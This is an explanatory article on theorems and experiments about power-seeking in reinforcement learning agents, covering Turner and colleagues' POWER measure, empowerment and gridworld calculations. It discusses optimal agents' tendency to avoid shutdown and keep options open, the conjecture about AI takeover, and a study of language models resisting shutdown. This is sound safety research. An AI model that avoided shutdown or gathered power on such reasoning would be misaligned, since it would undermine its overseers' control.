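# Experimental tests of power-seeking in reinforcement learning agents

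## What the theorems predict about agents and their options

In AI research, power-seeking means behaviour that leaves an agent better able to achieve a wide range of goals, for instance by staying in operation, keeping options open or gathering resources. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured that highly capable goal-directed systems would tend to behave this way whatever their final goals, since survival and resources help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that the fear of such behaviour comes from picturing machines as people.

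Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the dispute a mathematical form by proving that in many environments most goals make it optimal to stay alive and keep a range of options available. Researchers have looked for evidence of this behaviour in small grid worlds and several kinds of video game. Some solve an environment exactly without training an agent, while others train an agent and record what it does. The difference matters because the theorems describe optimal behaviour, and a trained agent may be far from optimal.

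### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning, second edition*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, describes an agent that interacts with an uncertain environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The environment consists of states. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and dodging ghosts, a state is whatever the screen shows at one moment. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes with an element of chance.

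A reward function assigns a number to each state. Pac-Man's ordinary score comes from one reward function, but the same maze and ghosts could be paired with any other, including one that gives its highest number to an arbitrary screen. The theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function.

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. The closer γ is to 1, the more far-sighted the agent is. As γ approaches 1, the average reward per step over an endless future increasingly determines which options the agent prefers, and the reward from any state it visits only once becomes negligible.

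A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible under a given reward function. In a small environment with known rules, a computer can calculate an optimal policy, called a computed policy, without learning from experience. A trained agent learns its behaviour from experience, usually with a neural network, and that behaviour may not be optimal.

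Researchers often represent shutdown or death as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. In the theorems, the reward function assigns a number to shutdown as it does to every other state, and an agent that enters shutdown receives that reward at every step from then on. Shutdown has no built-in penalty, so if optimal policies avoid it, they must do so for another reason.

### A fork with four endings

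For example, a robot might start at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a terminal state that represents shutdown. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, then moves to one of three other terminal states, A, B or C. It cannot turn back, and it cannot wait at the fork or the junction.

An agent at a fork can go left to shutdown or right to one of three other terminal states. If it maximises average reward, only the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four terminal states in 24 ways. In six of these, shutdown gets the 4 and the optimal policy goes left. In the other 18, a state on the right gets the 4 and the optimal policy goes right. The theory therefore predicts that going right is optimal for 75% of these reward functions, entirely because three of the four terminal states are on the right.

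Turner and colleagues call such a family of rearrangements an orbit. It contains every reward function that can be made by rearranging a given function's rewards among the states. The fork's full orbit also includes rearrangements involving the start and the junction. With six different rewards for six states, there are 720 arrangements, and right is optimal in 540 of them, which is again 75%.

Left is strictly optimal when shutdown has a higher reward than the other three endings. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of A, B or C makes right optimal instead. These three swaps produce three different arrangements, and no two left-favouring arrangements lead to the same one, so every orbit contains at least three times as many arrangements that favour right as arrangements that favour left.

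In these theorems, right is optimal for "most reward functions" if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left. The condition applies even to the orbits of reward functions chosen as difficult cases, such as the one that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state. That function's orbit has six members, one for each state that could have the 1. One member makes left optimal and three make right optimal. The other two put the 1 on the start or the junction, and under average reward every route is then equally good.

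By this definition, "most" means only at least half of the members of each orbit, which is all the 2021 paper guaranteed. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a stronger bound. If there are n other places to end up for every terminal state the agent might avoid, then avoiding those states is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of each orbit, or three-quarters when n is 3. Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* applies this to large environments, where survival leads to an enormous number of possible endings and death to very few. Survival is then optimal for nearly every member of every orbit.

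Experimenters rarely list a whole orbit. Instead, they sample reward functions and count how often an action is optimal to estimate its optimality probability. They commonly use IID rewards, meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, for example a random number between 0 and 1. If that distribution is continuous, the fork's four endings are equally likely to have the highest reward, so an experimenter who samples 1,000 reward functions and solves the fork for each should find right optimal in about 750. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal exposition of the theory, gives a less artificial example, a late position in noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent. All but one of the available moves end the game, and the remaining move keeps five other final boards within reach. For a far-sighted player, that move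 is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each of the others for 10%.

The fork's 75% holds only for far-sighted agents. With discounting, right is optimal when (1 − γ) times the junction's reward plus γ times the best reward among A, B and C exceeds shutdown's reward. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the junction's reward averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4. The chance that shutdown's reward falls below a given number between 0 and 1 equals that number, so the optimality probability of going right is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. This probability is 50% for a completely short-sighted agent, 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9. Turner's post shows the same effect with two endings on the far side of a waiting state, where the probability rises from a half to two-thirds. Finding no preference for options at a low discount factor is therefore not evidence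 against the theory.

### Two results that experiments can test

Proposition 6.9 of the 2021 paper concerns keeping options open. It compares two actions in the same state and asks what the agent can do after each. "What the agent can do" has an exact sense here: every policy produces a pattern of visits, with a discounted count of the time it spends in each state, and the options after an action are all the patterns that policies taking it can produce. The proposition needs two conditions:

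- The options after one action must contain a copy of the options after the other. That is, swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn every pattern available after the poorer action into one available after the richer action.
- The agent must have no other way into either region. It can reach the states behind each action only by taking that action, or an equivalent one, at once.

When both conditions hold, the richer action is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. Under a closely related condition, it also tends to lead to states with more POWER, the paper's formal measure of power, which averages the best achievable future reward over many reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two rooms that have the same layout, except that the agent can settle in either of two inner states in the right-hand room and in only one in the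 left-hand room. The right-hand room therefore has a counterpart for everything the agent can do in the left-hand room, plus one more option.

The fork above fails the copying condition because shutdown is one step away and the other endings are two, so no relabelling turns the left-hand pattern into a right-hand one. Adding a one-state corridor before shutdown satisfies the condition, since the corridor can then swap places with the junction, and shutdown with A. Without the corridor, left can even be optimal in most arrangements of the rewards. For example, if the six states have rewards of −1, −10, −100, −1,000, −10,000 and −100,000 and γ is 1/2, left is optimal in 396 of the 720 arrangements (55%), because a single pass through a heavily penalised junction can outweigh everything gained afterwards. Turner's post contains a starker counterexample, in which a dead end is optimal about 91%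 of the time when rewards are concentrated near the top of their range.

Corollary 6.14 covers only agents that maximise average reward, not a range of discount factors, but it applies to far more environments. Suppose an agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay forever. For any one of these states, most reward functions make ending up elsewhere at least as good as settling there. If there are three or more such states, it is false that most reward functions make settling there at least as good as ending up elsewhere. The length of the route doesn't matter, because events that happen only once don't affect average reward.

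The corollary applies only to where agents end up. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room will tend not to stay in the exact centre forever, but it may well cross the centre on its way to another spot. An agent cannot leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so policies that tend not to end in shutdown must also tend never to enter it. This is the paper's argument that optimal agents avoid being switched off. It holds for average reward, a restriction that later summaries sometimes drop. For example, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) derives the ranking of shutdown below the two rooms for any discount factor, although a footnote refers readers to the corollary for the full argument.

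The paper's best-known illustration applies the corollary to Pac-Man, keeping the game's maze and ghosts but discarding its scoring. In the position shown, a ghost is on the left, and a player who goes that way dies and enters a "game over" state that displays the final configuration forever. Going in other directions keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach. So for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward does not go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the real score. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the example to three endings (death by the ghost, a cherry and an apple) with values of 10, 5 and 0. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible assignments of these values, and surviving is optimal in the other four.

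The Pac-Man result shows only that optimal policies tend to avoid dying *immediately*. A policy may survive the first ghost and later reach a different final screen, which may also show a dead Pac-Man. The conclusion follows from the corollary and the structure of the maze, and no one trained an agent or computed a policy for the full game.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The 2021 theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent observes the whole state and rewards depend on the state. The environment may be random, but irregular randomness can break the symmetries that the more general results need. The theorems also assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards that arrive separately at each time step, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts as a limitation.

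Another limit is that every rearrangement in an orbit counts equally, although people who write reward functions do not choose among rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some members of an orbit are more likely to occur in practice than others. Practical reward functions also tend to depend on a few features of the state, such as how many pellets are left. Shuffling the rewards of individual screens usually produces a rule that nobody could write in terms of those features. An experiment that draws a separate random number for every state tests the theorem under its own assumptions, but does not show how often the objectives people actually write have the same effect.

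The paper conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment. None of the theorems establishes this, because they compare sets of options open to one agent, and an agent can keep its own options open without taking anything from others. The paper also says that there is not yet a formal understanding of whether, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower others. Thorstad observes that the conjecture is given without extended argument, which seems a fair description of the passage. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) similarly says that he proves reasonably broad conditions under which instrumental convergence holds, and *predicts* that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

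The step from optimal policies to learned ones is also unproven in general. Turner et al. (2021) expect their main conclusions to carry over but caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli later proved theorems that do not require optimality. These concern whether changes to an agent's parameters, such as its rewards, can redirect its choices. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that training leaves the agent with a reward function of its own, which need not be the one its designers used. They treated this function as chosen at random from all those under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then considered a new situation where the agent can choose to shut down and cannot return to any state it saw in training. The unfamiliar states could carry any rewards without affecting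 how the agent behaved in training, so the swapping argument from the fork applies to them. If the agent can reach n states that it could go on revisiting, and the discount factor is high enough, at least n/(n+1) of the candidate reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown, which is again three-quarters when n is 3.

This proof applies to trained agents only if training works as it assumes. Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions: that the agent learns a goal, that the goal is drawn at random from the compatible ones, that rewards are never negative, and that the new situation is cut off from the old. They did not train any agents to test these assumptions. Turner has become much more doubtful about applying the earlier theory. In May 2023 he added a note to his posts on the optimal-policy theorems, calling them correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant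 to alignment". He argued that in real training, reward mostly serves to adjust a network and does not become the network's goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on these theorems, still treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

### Three questions for an experiment

The theory raises three separate questions for experimenters. One is whether states with more options score higher on a measure of power. In a small environment, a computer can answer this exactly, and the only agent needed is a computed policy.

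A separate question is whether most reward functions make it optimal to head for high-POWER states. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where they don't. One action there leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet for far-sighted agents with uniformly random rewards, the detour to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Testing this question requires sampling many reward functions and finding an optimal policy for each.

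The theorems about optimal policies cannot settle whether trained agents go to the states that offer more options. The same paper describes an environment with 10 to the power of ten billion actions. The left branch has two endings, and half of the actions lead to each. The right branch has three endings, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the remaining actions lead to the third. An optimal policy therefore has more options on the right. A learner that explores by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare endings, so it will find two endings on the left and only one on the right.

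## How experimenters measure power

Turner and colleagues base their measure on an idea from philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In reinforcement learning, each reward function can stand for a goal, and the most reward an agent could collect from a state shows how well placed it is to pursue that goal. POWER averages this over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

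Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for that state. V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects from s onwards, including R(s).

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards and lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

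If each state's reward on the fork from the previous section is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, because an agent there receives the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. An agent at the junction can move to the best of A, B and C, whose reward averages 3/4, and stay there, so the junction has a POWER of 3/4 at every discount factor γ. At the start, POWER rises with γ, from 2/3 for a completely short-sighted agent to 4/5 for a far-sighted one, which in effect picks the best of all four endings.

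A far-sighted agent's POWER therefore falls from 4/5 to 3/4 when it goes right, and then to 1/2 when it enters A, B or C. Going right still counts as power-seeking because Turner and colleagues define the term by comparing actions, and going left drops POWER straight to 1/2. An agent that has reached its goal in A has the same POWER as one that has shut down, so the result depends on when the experimenter measures it. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, suggests plotting POWER along an agent's whole route. He expects it to rise while the agent gathers options and fall as the agent commits to its goal.

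An option adds less POWER if the agent cannot make full use of it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can either stay in one state or alternate between it and a neighbouring state. If the agent could settle in whichever state was better, its POWER would be 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. Because it can visit the neighbour only every other step, its POWER falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

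### Estimating POWER by sampling

In larger environments, experimenters estimate POWER without training any agents, by drawing reward functions at random, solving the environment for each one and averaging the results. Harris drew rewards between 0 and 1 independently from the same distribution, then used value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to until the values settle. Gladstone AI released the software as POWERplay.

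The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. At the junction, the best of three rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so 1,000 reward functions give a standard error of about 0.006, and an estimate will usually fall between 0.74 and 0.76. For shutdown, the standard error is about 0.009, still far smaller than the difference between 1/2 and 3/4.

Neighbouring cells in a gridworld are harder to tell apart. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, which experimenters could easily miss if they used a separate sample of 1,000 reward functions for each cell. They can solve this by using the same sample for both cells. The limit of 0.01 applies to each reward function separately, so the standard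 error of the average difference is at most about 0.0003.

Every POWER score depends on the distribution from which rewards are drawn, and drawing a larger sample does not change this. If the distribution always put the only reward on shutdown, for example, shutdown would have the highest possible POWER. Experimenters who draw rewards uniformly at random are therefore following a convention.

### When the powerful state is a detour

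The previous section mentioned an environment where, for far-sighted agents, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. That action leads north to a state from which the agent can reach three long-run outcomes, so the state's POWER is 3/4. The alternative leads north-east to a state from which it can reach only two of those three, so that state's POWER is 2/3. The outcome reachable only from the northern state is the best one for a third of reward functions, and going north is optimal only for those, since it is a longer route to the other two outcomes.

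This can happen because the two regions overlap. They don't overlap on the fork, because the agent cannot turn back. When the sets of long-run outcomes are separate like this and one contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends to give the agent more POWER and to be optimal under average reward. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

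More generally, optimality probability ignores how much better the best action is, while POWER averages the amount of reward available. An action that is slightly better for most reward functions and much worse for the rest can be optimal more often and still lead to less POWER. So if agents bypass a high-POWER state, that is evidence against the theory only if the experimenter has also checked that going there was usually optimal.

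### Agents that do not know all their options

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with this assumption using a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it seems wrong to say that the player has the power to win.

A version of POWER for imperfect agents replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the policy the agent would follow. The experimenter draws a reward function, obtains the agent's policy for it and takes the weighted average of the rewards that this policy collects after the current state. The score is the mean of these averages over many reward functions. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the score equals ordinary POWER.

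Turner and colleagues apply this to the environment described at the end of the previous section, with two endings on the left and three on the right, two of which are almost impossible to find by chance. They describe three stages of learning. At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random, so it gets an average reward. Later it knows how to reach every ending except the two rare ones, and it can pick the best of three. Finally it knows the whole environment and can pick the best of five. With uniform rewards and a far-sighted agent, the scores are:

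| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare endings | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the middle stage, the agent gains more power by going left, although ordinary POWER is higher on the right. An experimenter who applied ordinary POWER to the half-trained agent would wrongly conclude that it was avoiding power. The modified measure suits trained agents better because they can only use the options they have discovered.

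The modified measure takes much more computation to estimate. A trained network normally provides a policy only for the reward function it was trained on, so the experimenter has to train a new agent for every reward function in the sample. The results also depend on the learning algorithm, the length of training and random variation between runs. The score can rise because the agent has learned more, even if it has not moved to a better position.

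### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, needs no reward functions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. In information theory, channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender can reliably get through a channel. Here the agent's actions are the message, which gets through to the extent that different actions lead to observably different results.

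If nothing in the environment is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent could be in after a set number of steps. On the fork, two-step empowerment is 2 bits at the start (four possible end states), about 1.6 bits at the junction (three) and 0 bits at shutdown (one). In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach about 11 cells from the worst position and about 46 from the best.

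Salge and colleagues argue for empowerment because an agent can calculate it from local knowledge, without a map of the whole environment or a particular task. It also applies to very different systems, such as a bacterium surrounded by sugar or a person with money in the bank. An agent that maximises empowerment has a built-in reason to avoid death, because a dead agent has no influence and therefore zero empowerment. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the other cells, so a local calculation gives some information about the whole layout. Salge and colleagues note that this relationship can fail if the environment is different in character beyond the agent's horizon.

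Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, under certain conditions, high empowerment guarantees some ability to pursue unknown goals. They considered an agent that has learned a set of skills, receives a random reward function and picks the best skill for it. The agent's average return over reward functions is closely related to POWER. If the environment has finitely many states and the rewards are drawn independently from a suitably scaled bell curve centred on zero, this average is at least about half the information, measured in natural units, that the skills convey about the agent's future state.

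Even with this guarantee, empowerment can rank states in the wrong order. Ji and colleagues compare an agent that can reliably reach either of two endings with one that can aim for any of three but sometimes lands on the wrong one. The first has more empowerment, although the second can earn more on average. For example, if the second agent reaches its chosen ending 85% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two with equal probability, it has about 0.83 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for the first agent. Its POWER with uniform rewards, however, is about 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the first. Ji and colleagues also show that when rewards vary only in ways the agent cannot influence, a state can have very high empowerment and almost no value for pursuing goals.

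Turner and colleagues give two further cases where empowerment misleads. In one, its value depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. The other compares two environments in which the agent visits a black state and later a red one, but can choose the two independently in only one of them. Empowerment is identical in both, because it depends only on where the agent could be at a single moment. POWER is higher where the choices are independent, because the agent can then reach both the black state and the red state it wants. In a simple version with two states of each colour, uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER is 0.67 with independent choices and 0.62 if each black state leads to only one red state. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might fix this.

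A long horizon causes a different problem. Given 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every cell from every other, so all cells have the same empowerment. If every move is reversible, POWER also evens out as γ approaches 1, because its values at neighbouring cells can differ by at most 1 − γ.

Empowerment is also hard to calculate. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, from 3,125 for five steps in the maze to nearly 10 million for ten. Channel capacity is notoriously demanding to compute, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), so researchers usually approximate it.

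All of this concerns what an agent *could* do, which Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment. Effective empowerment measures how much an agent's actual choices influence its future, and researchers can estimate it from recorded behaviour. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did this for agents built on language models in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly, their estimates correlated with the true values at 0.80 to 0.94.

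Effective empowerment is a poor test of power-seeking. Song and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with task performance, so a high score may only mean that the agent is competent. A low score doesn't rule out power-seeking either. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, that action conveys no information and so adds nothing to the score, even if it disables an off-switch.

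### Behavioural proxies

Many experimenters record something simpler than POWER or empowerment: how long an agent survives, how many states it can reach, what items it holds, or whether it disables an off-switch. All four can have causes unrelated to keeping options open.

Survival time depends heavily on how the software treats the end of an episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that imitation learning algorithms often implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the episode ends. If all other rewards are positive, the agent has an incentive to stay alive even if it achieves nothing else. If they are all negative, it has an incentive to end the episode as soon as possible.

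In the fork, if shutdown is worth 0 and every other state has a random reward between 0 and 1, right is optimal for every reward function. If the other rewards lie between −1 and 0, left is always optimal, even though the agent has the same options. But in the theorems, adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because shutdown's reward shifts too. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for this bias. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode by moving to a third. The reward is always +1 in one version and always −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in preference for long episodes does well in the first version and badly in the second.

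Training methods can also favour survival for reasons unrelated to reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed sets of recorded data, without letting them try actions. One task was to make a simulated hopping robot move forward without falling. Even when the researchers replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards' negatives, the trained agents kept the robot upright for longer than agents that simply imitated the data. They argue that this happens because the algorithms are pessimistic about anything missing from the data, and recordings of failed attempts tend to stop early. The agent therefore learns to stay in familiar situations, where the robot is mostly still standing.

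With only the random rewards, an experimenter might have mistaken the agents' preference for survival for instrumental convergence. The all-zero rewards rule that out because they make every policy optimal, so the preference must come from the algorithm or the data. Li and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a routine check on such methods.

Counting reachable states comes closer to the theory, but a simple count ignores how long each state takes to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) discounts by distance, so a state N steps away counts as γ^N. The average of this value over all states is almost the same as POWER for goals of the form "get to this state and stay there", provided the agent can stay in any state. *Low impact agency* (2023) groups reachability with the measure used in attainable utility preservation, a method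 that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals.

Any count of states depends on which states are treated as different. Salge and colleagues describe a gridworld with a box in the middle. Empowerment is highest near the box if the agent can push the box and see where it is, but it is the same everywhere if the agent can push the box without seeing it, even though the agent's actions have the same effects in both cases. The count should also cover the states an agent could reach rather than the ones it visits, because an agent that wanders at random may visit many states without seeking power.

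Items are a useful proxy for power only if they open up options. Ji and colleagues built a gridworld with a key that opens closed areas. A policy designed to maximise potential empowerment picked up the key and then went to the middle of the grid, from where it could reach the most. The key added power here, but an agent may also collect items because they earn reward, or by accident while exploring. An agent that spends an item to open a door may also have more options afterwards, even though it then holds fewer items.

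An agent may disable its off-switch for reasons other than seeking power, even though doing so looks like the most direct evidence of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2025 study of 16 language models that treated resistance to shutdown as a sign of self-preservation. The scenarios made a harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar criticism by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, that apparent resistance may result from conflicting instructions. A reinforcement learning agent might also disable a switch because shutdown earns zero reward and everything else earns a positive reward, or because the switch happens to be in its way.

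Varying the reward function helps to separate these explanations, as long as shutdown is the best ending under some of the sampled reward functions. On the fork with uniform rewards, shutdown is best under a quarter of them if the agent is far-sighted. An agent that always avoided shutdown would therefore not be following the optimal policies that the theorems describe, and the experimenter would need to look for another cause.

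## Exact calculations for one agent in a gridworld

In 2022 Edouard Harris and Simon Suo of Gladstone AI published a series of experiments on POWER. Harris knew of no earlier experiments on it. They used gridworlds, which are boards of square cells where an agent can stay put or move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. The first post in the series has one agent and three boards: an open 3-by-3 grid, a 7-by-7 maze with 31 open cells, and a 20-by-20 board in the shape of a robot's face, with 220 open cells.

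In these experiments, a computer used the complete rules of each board to calculate policies by value iteration for many sets of IID uniform rewards. No agent learned from experience, although Harris writes that the policies were "learned via value iteration".

### How value iteration works

A cell's value, the V* in the POWER formula, is awkward to calculate directly, because it depends on the values of the neighbouring cells, which depend in turn on the values of theirs. Value iteration starts from a wrong guess and corrects it repeatedly:

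1. Set the value of every cell to zero.
2. For each cell, find the highest current value among the cells the agent could be in after one step, including the cell itself. Multiply it by the discount factor γ and add the cell's own reward. This is the cell's new value.
3. Repeat step 2 with the new values until they stop changing.
4. Read off the optimal policy, which is to move from each cell to whichever reachable cell has the highest value.

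For example, take a corridor of three cells with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and let γ be 1/2:

| Round | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 1.175 | 1.575 |
| Settled | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The optimal policy is to go to the right-hand cell and stay there. In this example, the remaining error halves with each round after the first because γ is 1/2. At γ = 0.99, the error may shrink by only 1% a round, so reducing it to a hundredth can take about 460 rounds instead of seven.

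At γ = 1/2 the scaling factor in the POWER formula is 1, so this reward function's contribution to each cell's average is the cell's value minus its reward. This difference is 0.7 for the left cell and 0.9 for each of the other two.

The corridor is small enough to work out the full average by hand. From the middle, the agent can reach the best of the three cells in one step and stay there, so the middle cell's POWER is 3/4 at every discount factor. An agent at one end may need two steps. If the rewards are a for its own cell, b for the middle and c for the far end, its highest possible discounted average reward is the largest of a, b and (1 − γ)b + γc. Averaged over uniform rewards, this comes to (16 + γ + γ²)/24, which rises from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

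### From local junctions to the centre of the maze

On the 3-by-3 grid, Harris found, as he expected, that POWER is higher in cells with more options nearby. An agent in the centre has five choices, counting staying put, and is at most two steps from any other cell. In a corner it has three choices, and the opposite corner is four steps away. For a very short-sighted agent, only the next reward matters, so its POWER with k choices is the average value of the largest of k random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is k/(k + 1). That is 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 at the middle of a side and 5/6 in the centre.

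The maze gives the same pattern at γ = 0.01. POWER is highest at junctions, lowest at dead ends and intermediate in corridors, and it is roughly equal across all cells of the same kind. The definition of POWER fixes these values within narrow limits:

| Type of cell | Choices, including staying put | POWER at γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.667 to 0.670 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.750 to 0.753 |
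| Three-way junction | 4 | 0.800 to 0.802 |

The lower limit is what the agent gets by stepping to the best cell within reach and staying there. The upper limit is what it would get if it received the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.01, those later steps together carry only 1% of the weight.

Harris then compares two junctions that each offer four choices. One is at least 10 steps from the bottom right-hand corner of the maze, while the other is within seven steps of every cell. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. At γ = 0.99, the highest values are in a small group of cells near the centre of the maze, and a junction further out no longer has unusually high POWER just because it is a junction.

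An animation in the post shows one pattern changing to the other as the discount factor rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The change happens because the discount factor sets the weight on distant rewards. At γ = 0.5, a reward seven steps away has a weight of 0.008 and one 10 steps away a weight of 0.001, so neither affects the agent much. At γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.48 and 0.35, so the shorter route is a real advantage. At γ = 0.99, they are 0.93 and 0.90. The difference between the two weights is greatest at about γ = 0.89 and then shrinks, because a very patient agent loses little by arriving three steps later.

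The 220-cell board has a much more irregular layout, but the results are similar. Nearby openings determine POWER for a short-sighted agent, and longer-distance connections determine it for a far-sighted one. Harris says the effect is robustly reproducible and, anecdotally, appears at every scale and across environments.

### How large the differences are

Harris describes POWER as becoming "concentrated" in fewer cells as the agent becomes more far-sighted. He explains in a footnote that this compares the cells with one another at a given discount factor. The colours in each frame of the animation run from that frame's lowest value to its highest, so a bright cell at γ = 0.99 may have only slightly more POWER than a dark one.

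The absolute differences in POWER between cells shrink as γ approaches 1. POWER approaches 31/32, or about 0.97, in every cell of the maze, because a sufficiently patient agent can reach the best of the 31 cells from anywhere. In the three-cell corridor, the middle cell's advantage over an end cell falls from about 0.083 at γ = 0.01 to 0.00125 at γ = 0.99.

However, POWER is an average reward per step. The middle cell's advantage in total discounted reward is γ(2 + γ)/24, which rises from about 0.001 at γ = 0.01 to 0.12 at γ = 0.99. A central position saves the agent travelling time only once. A far-sighted agent values that saving more because it discounts later steps less, but the saving is a tiny share of the total reward it will collect. So the maps are useful for ranking positions, but they are a poor guide to how much an agent would give up to reach a better one.

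Harris also says that absolute POWER always increases with the planning horizon. On these boards it at least never falls, because an agent that can stay put will move only to reach something better. In other environments it can fall. For example, if a state leads to a choice of three cells that all lead to the same terminal state, its POWER drops from 3/4 to 1/2 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

### What the maps are evidence for

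The maps show that positions with more options score higher on POWER, the formal measure. This is a useful check that POWER matches the ordinary idea of a strong position. But for short-sighted agents the result was almost guaranteed, because the best of four random numbers is higher on average than the best of three. The pattern for far-sighted agents on the 220-cell board is more informative, because it would have been hard to work out by hand.

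These calculations don't show whether agents go to the high-POWER cells. The program solved the board for every sampled reward function, so Harris could have counted how many optimal policies head for the centre, but the post doesn't include that count. The answer isn't obvious. In the corridor, a far-sighted agent that starts in the middle, the cell with the most POWER, leaves it for two-thirds of reward functions, because the best cell is usually at one of the ends. On the 3-by-3 grid, it leaves the centre for eight-ninths of them. In the maze, each cell is the final destination for only one in 31 reward functions, whatever its POWER.

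This is consistent with the theorems. Corollary 6.14 of Turner and colleagues' paper implies that average-reward agents tend not to settle in any one cell. Their proposition about keeping options open doesn't apply to moves in the maze, because an agent that takes one branch can always turn back and take another.

Harris introduces the series by calling its results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". In context, this refers to the later experiments, in which two agents with unrelated goals tended to value conflicting positions. He is more careful about the single-agent maps, saying that the concentration of POWER "at least hints at" competition between far-sighted agents, but that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from experiments with only one agent.

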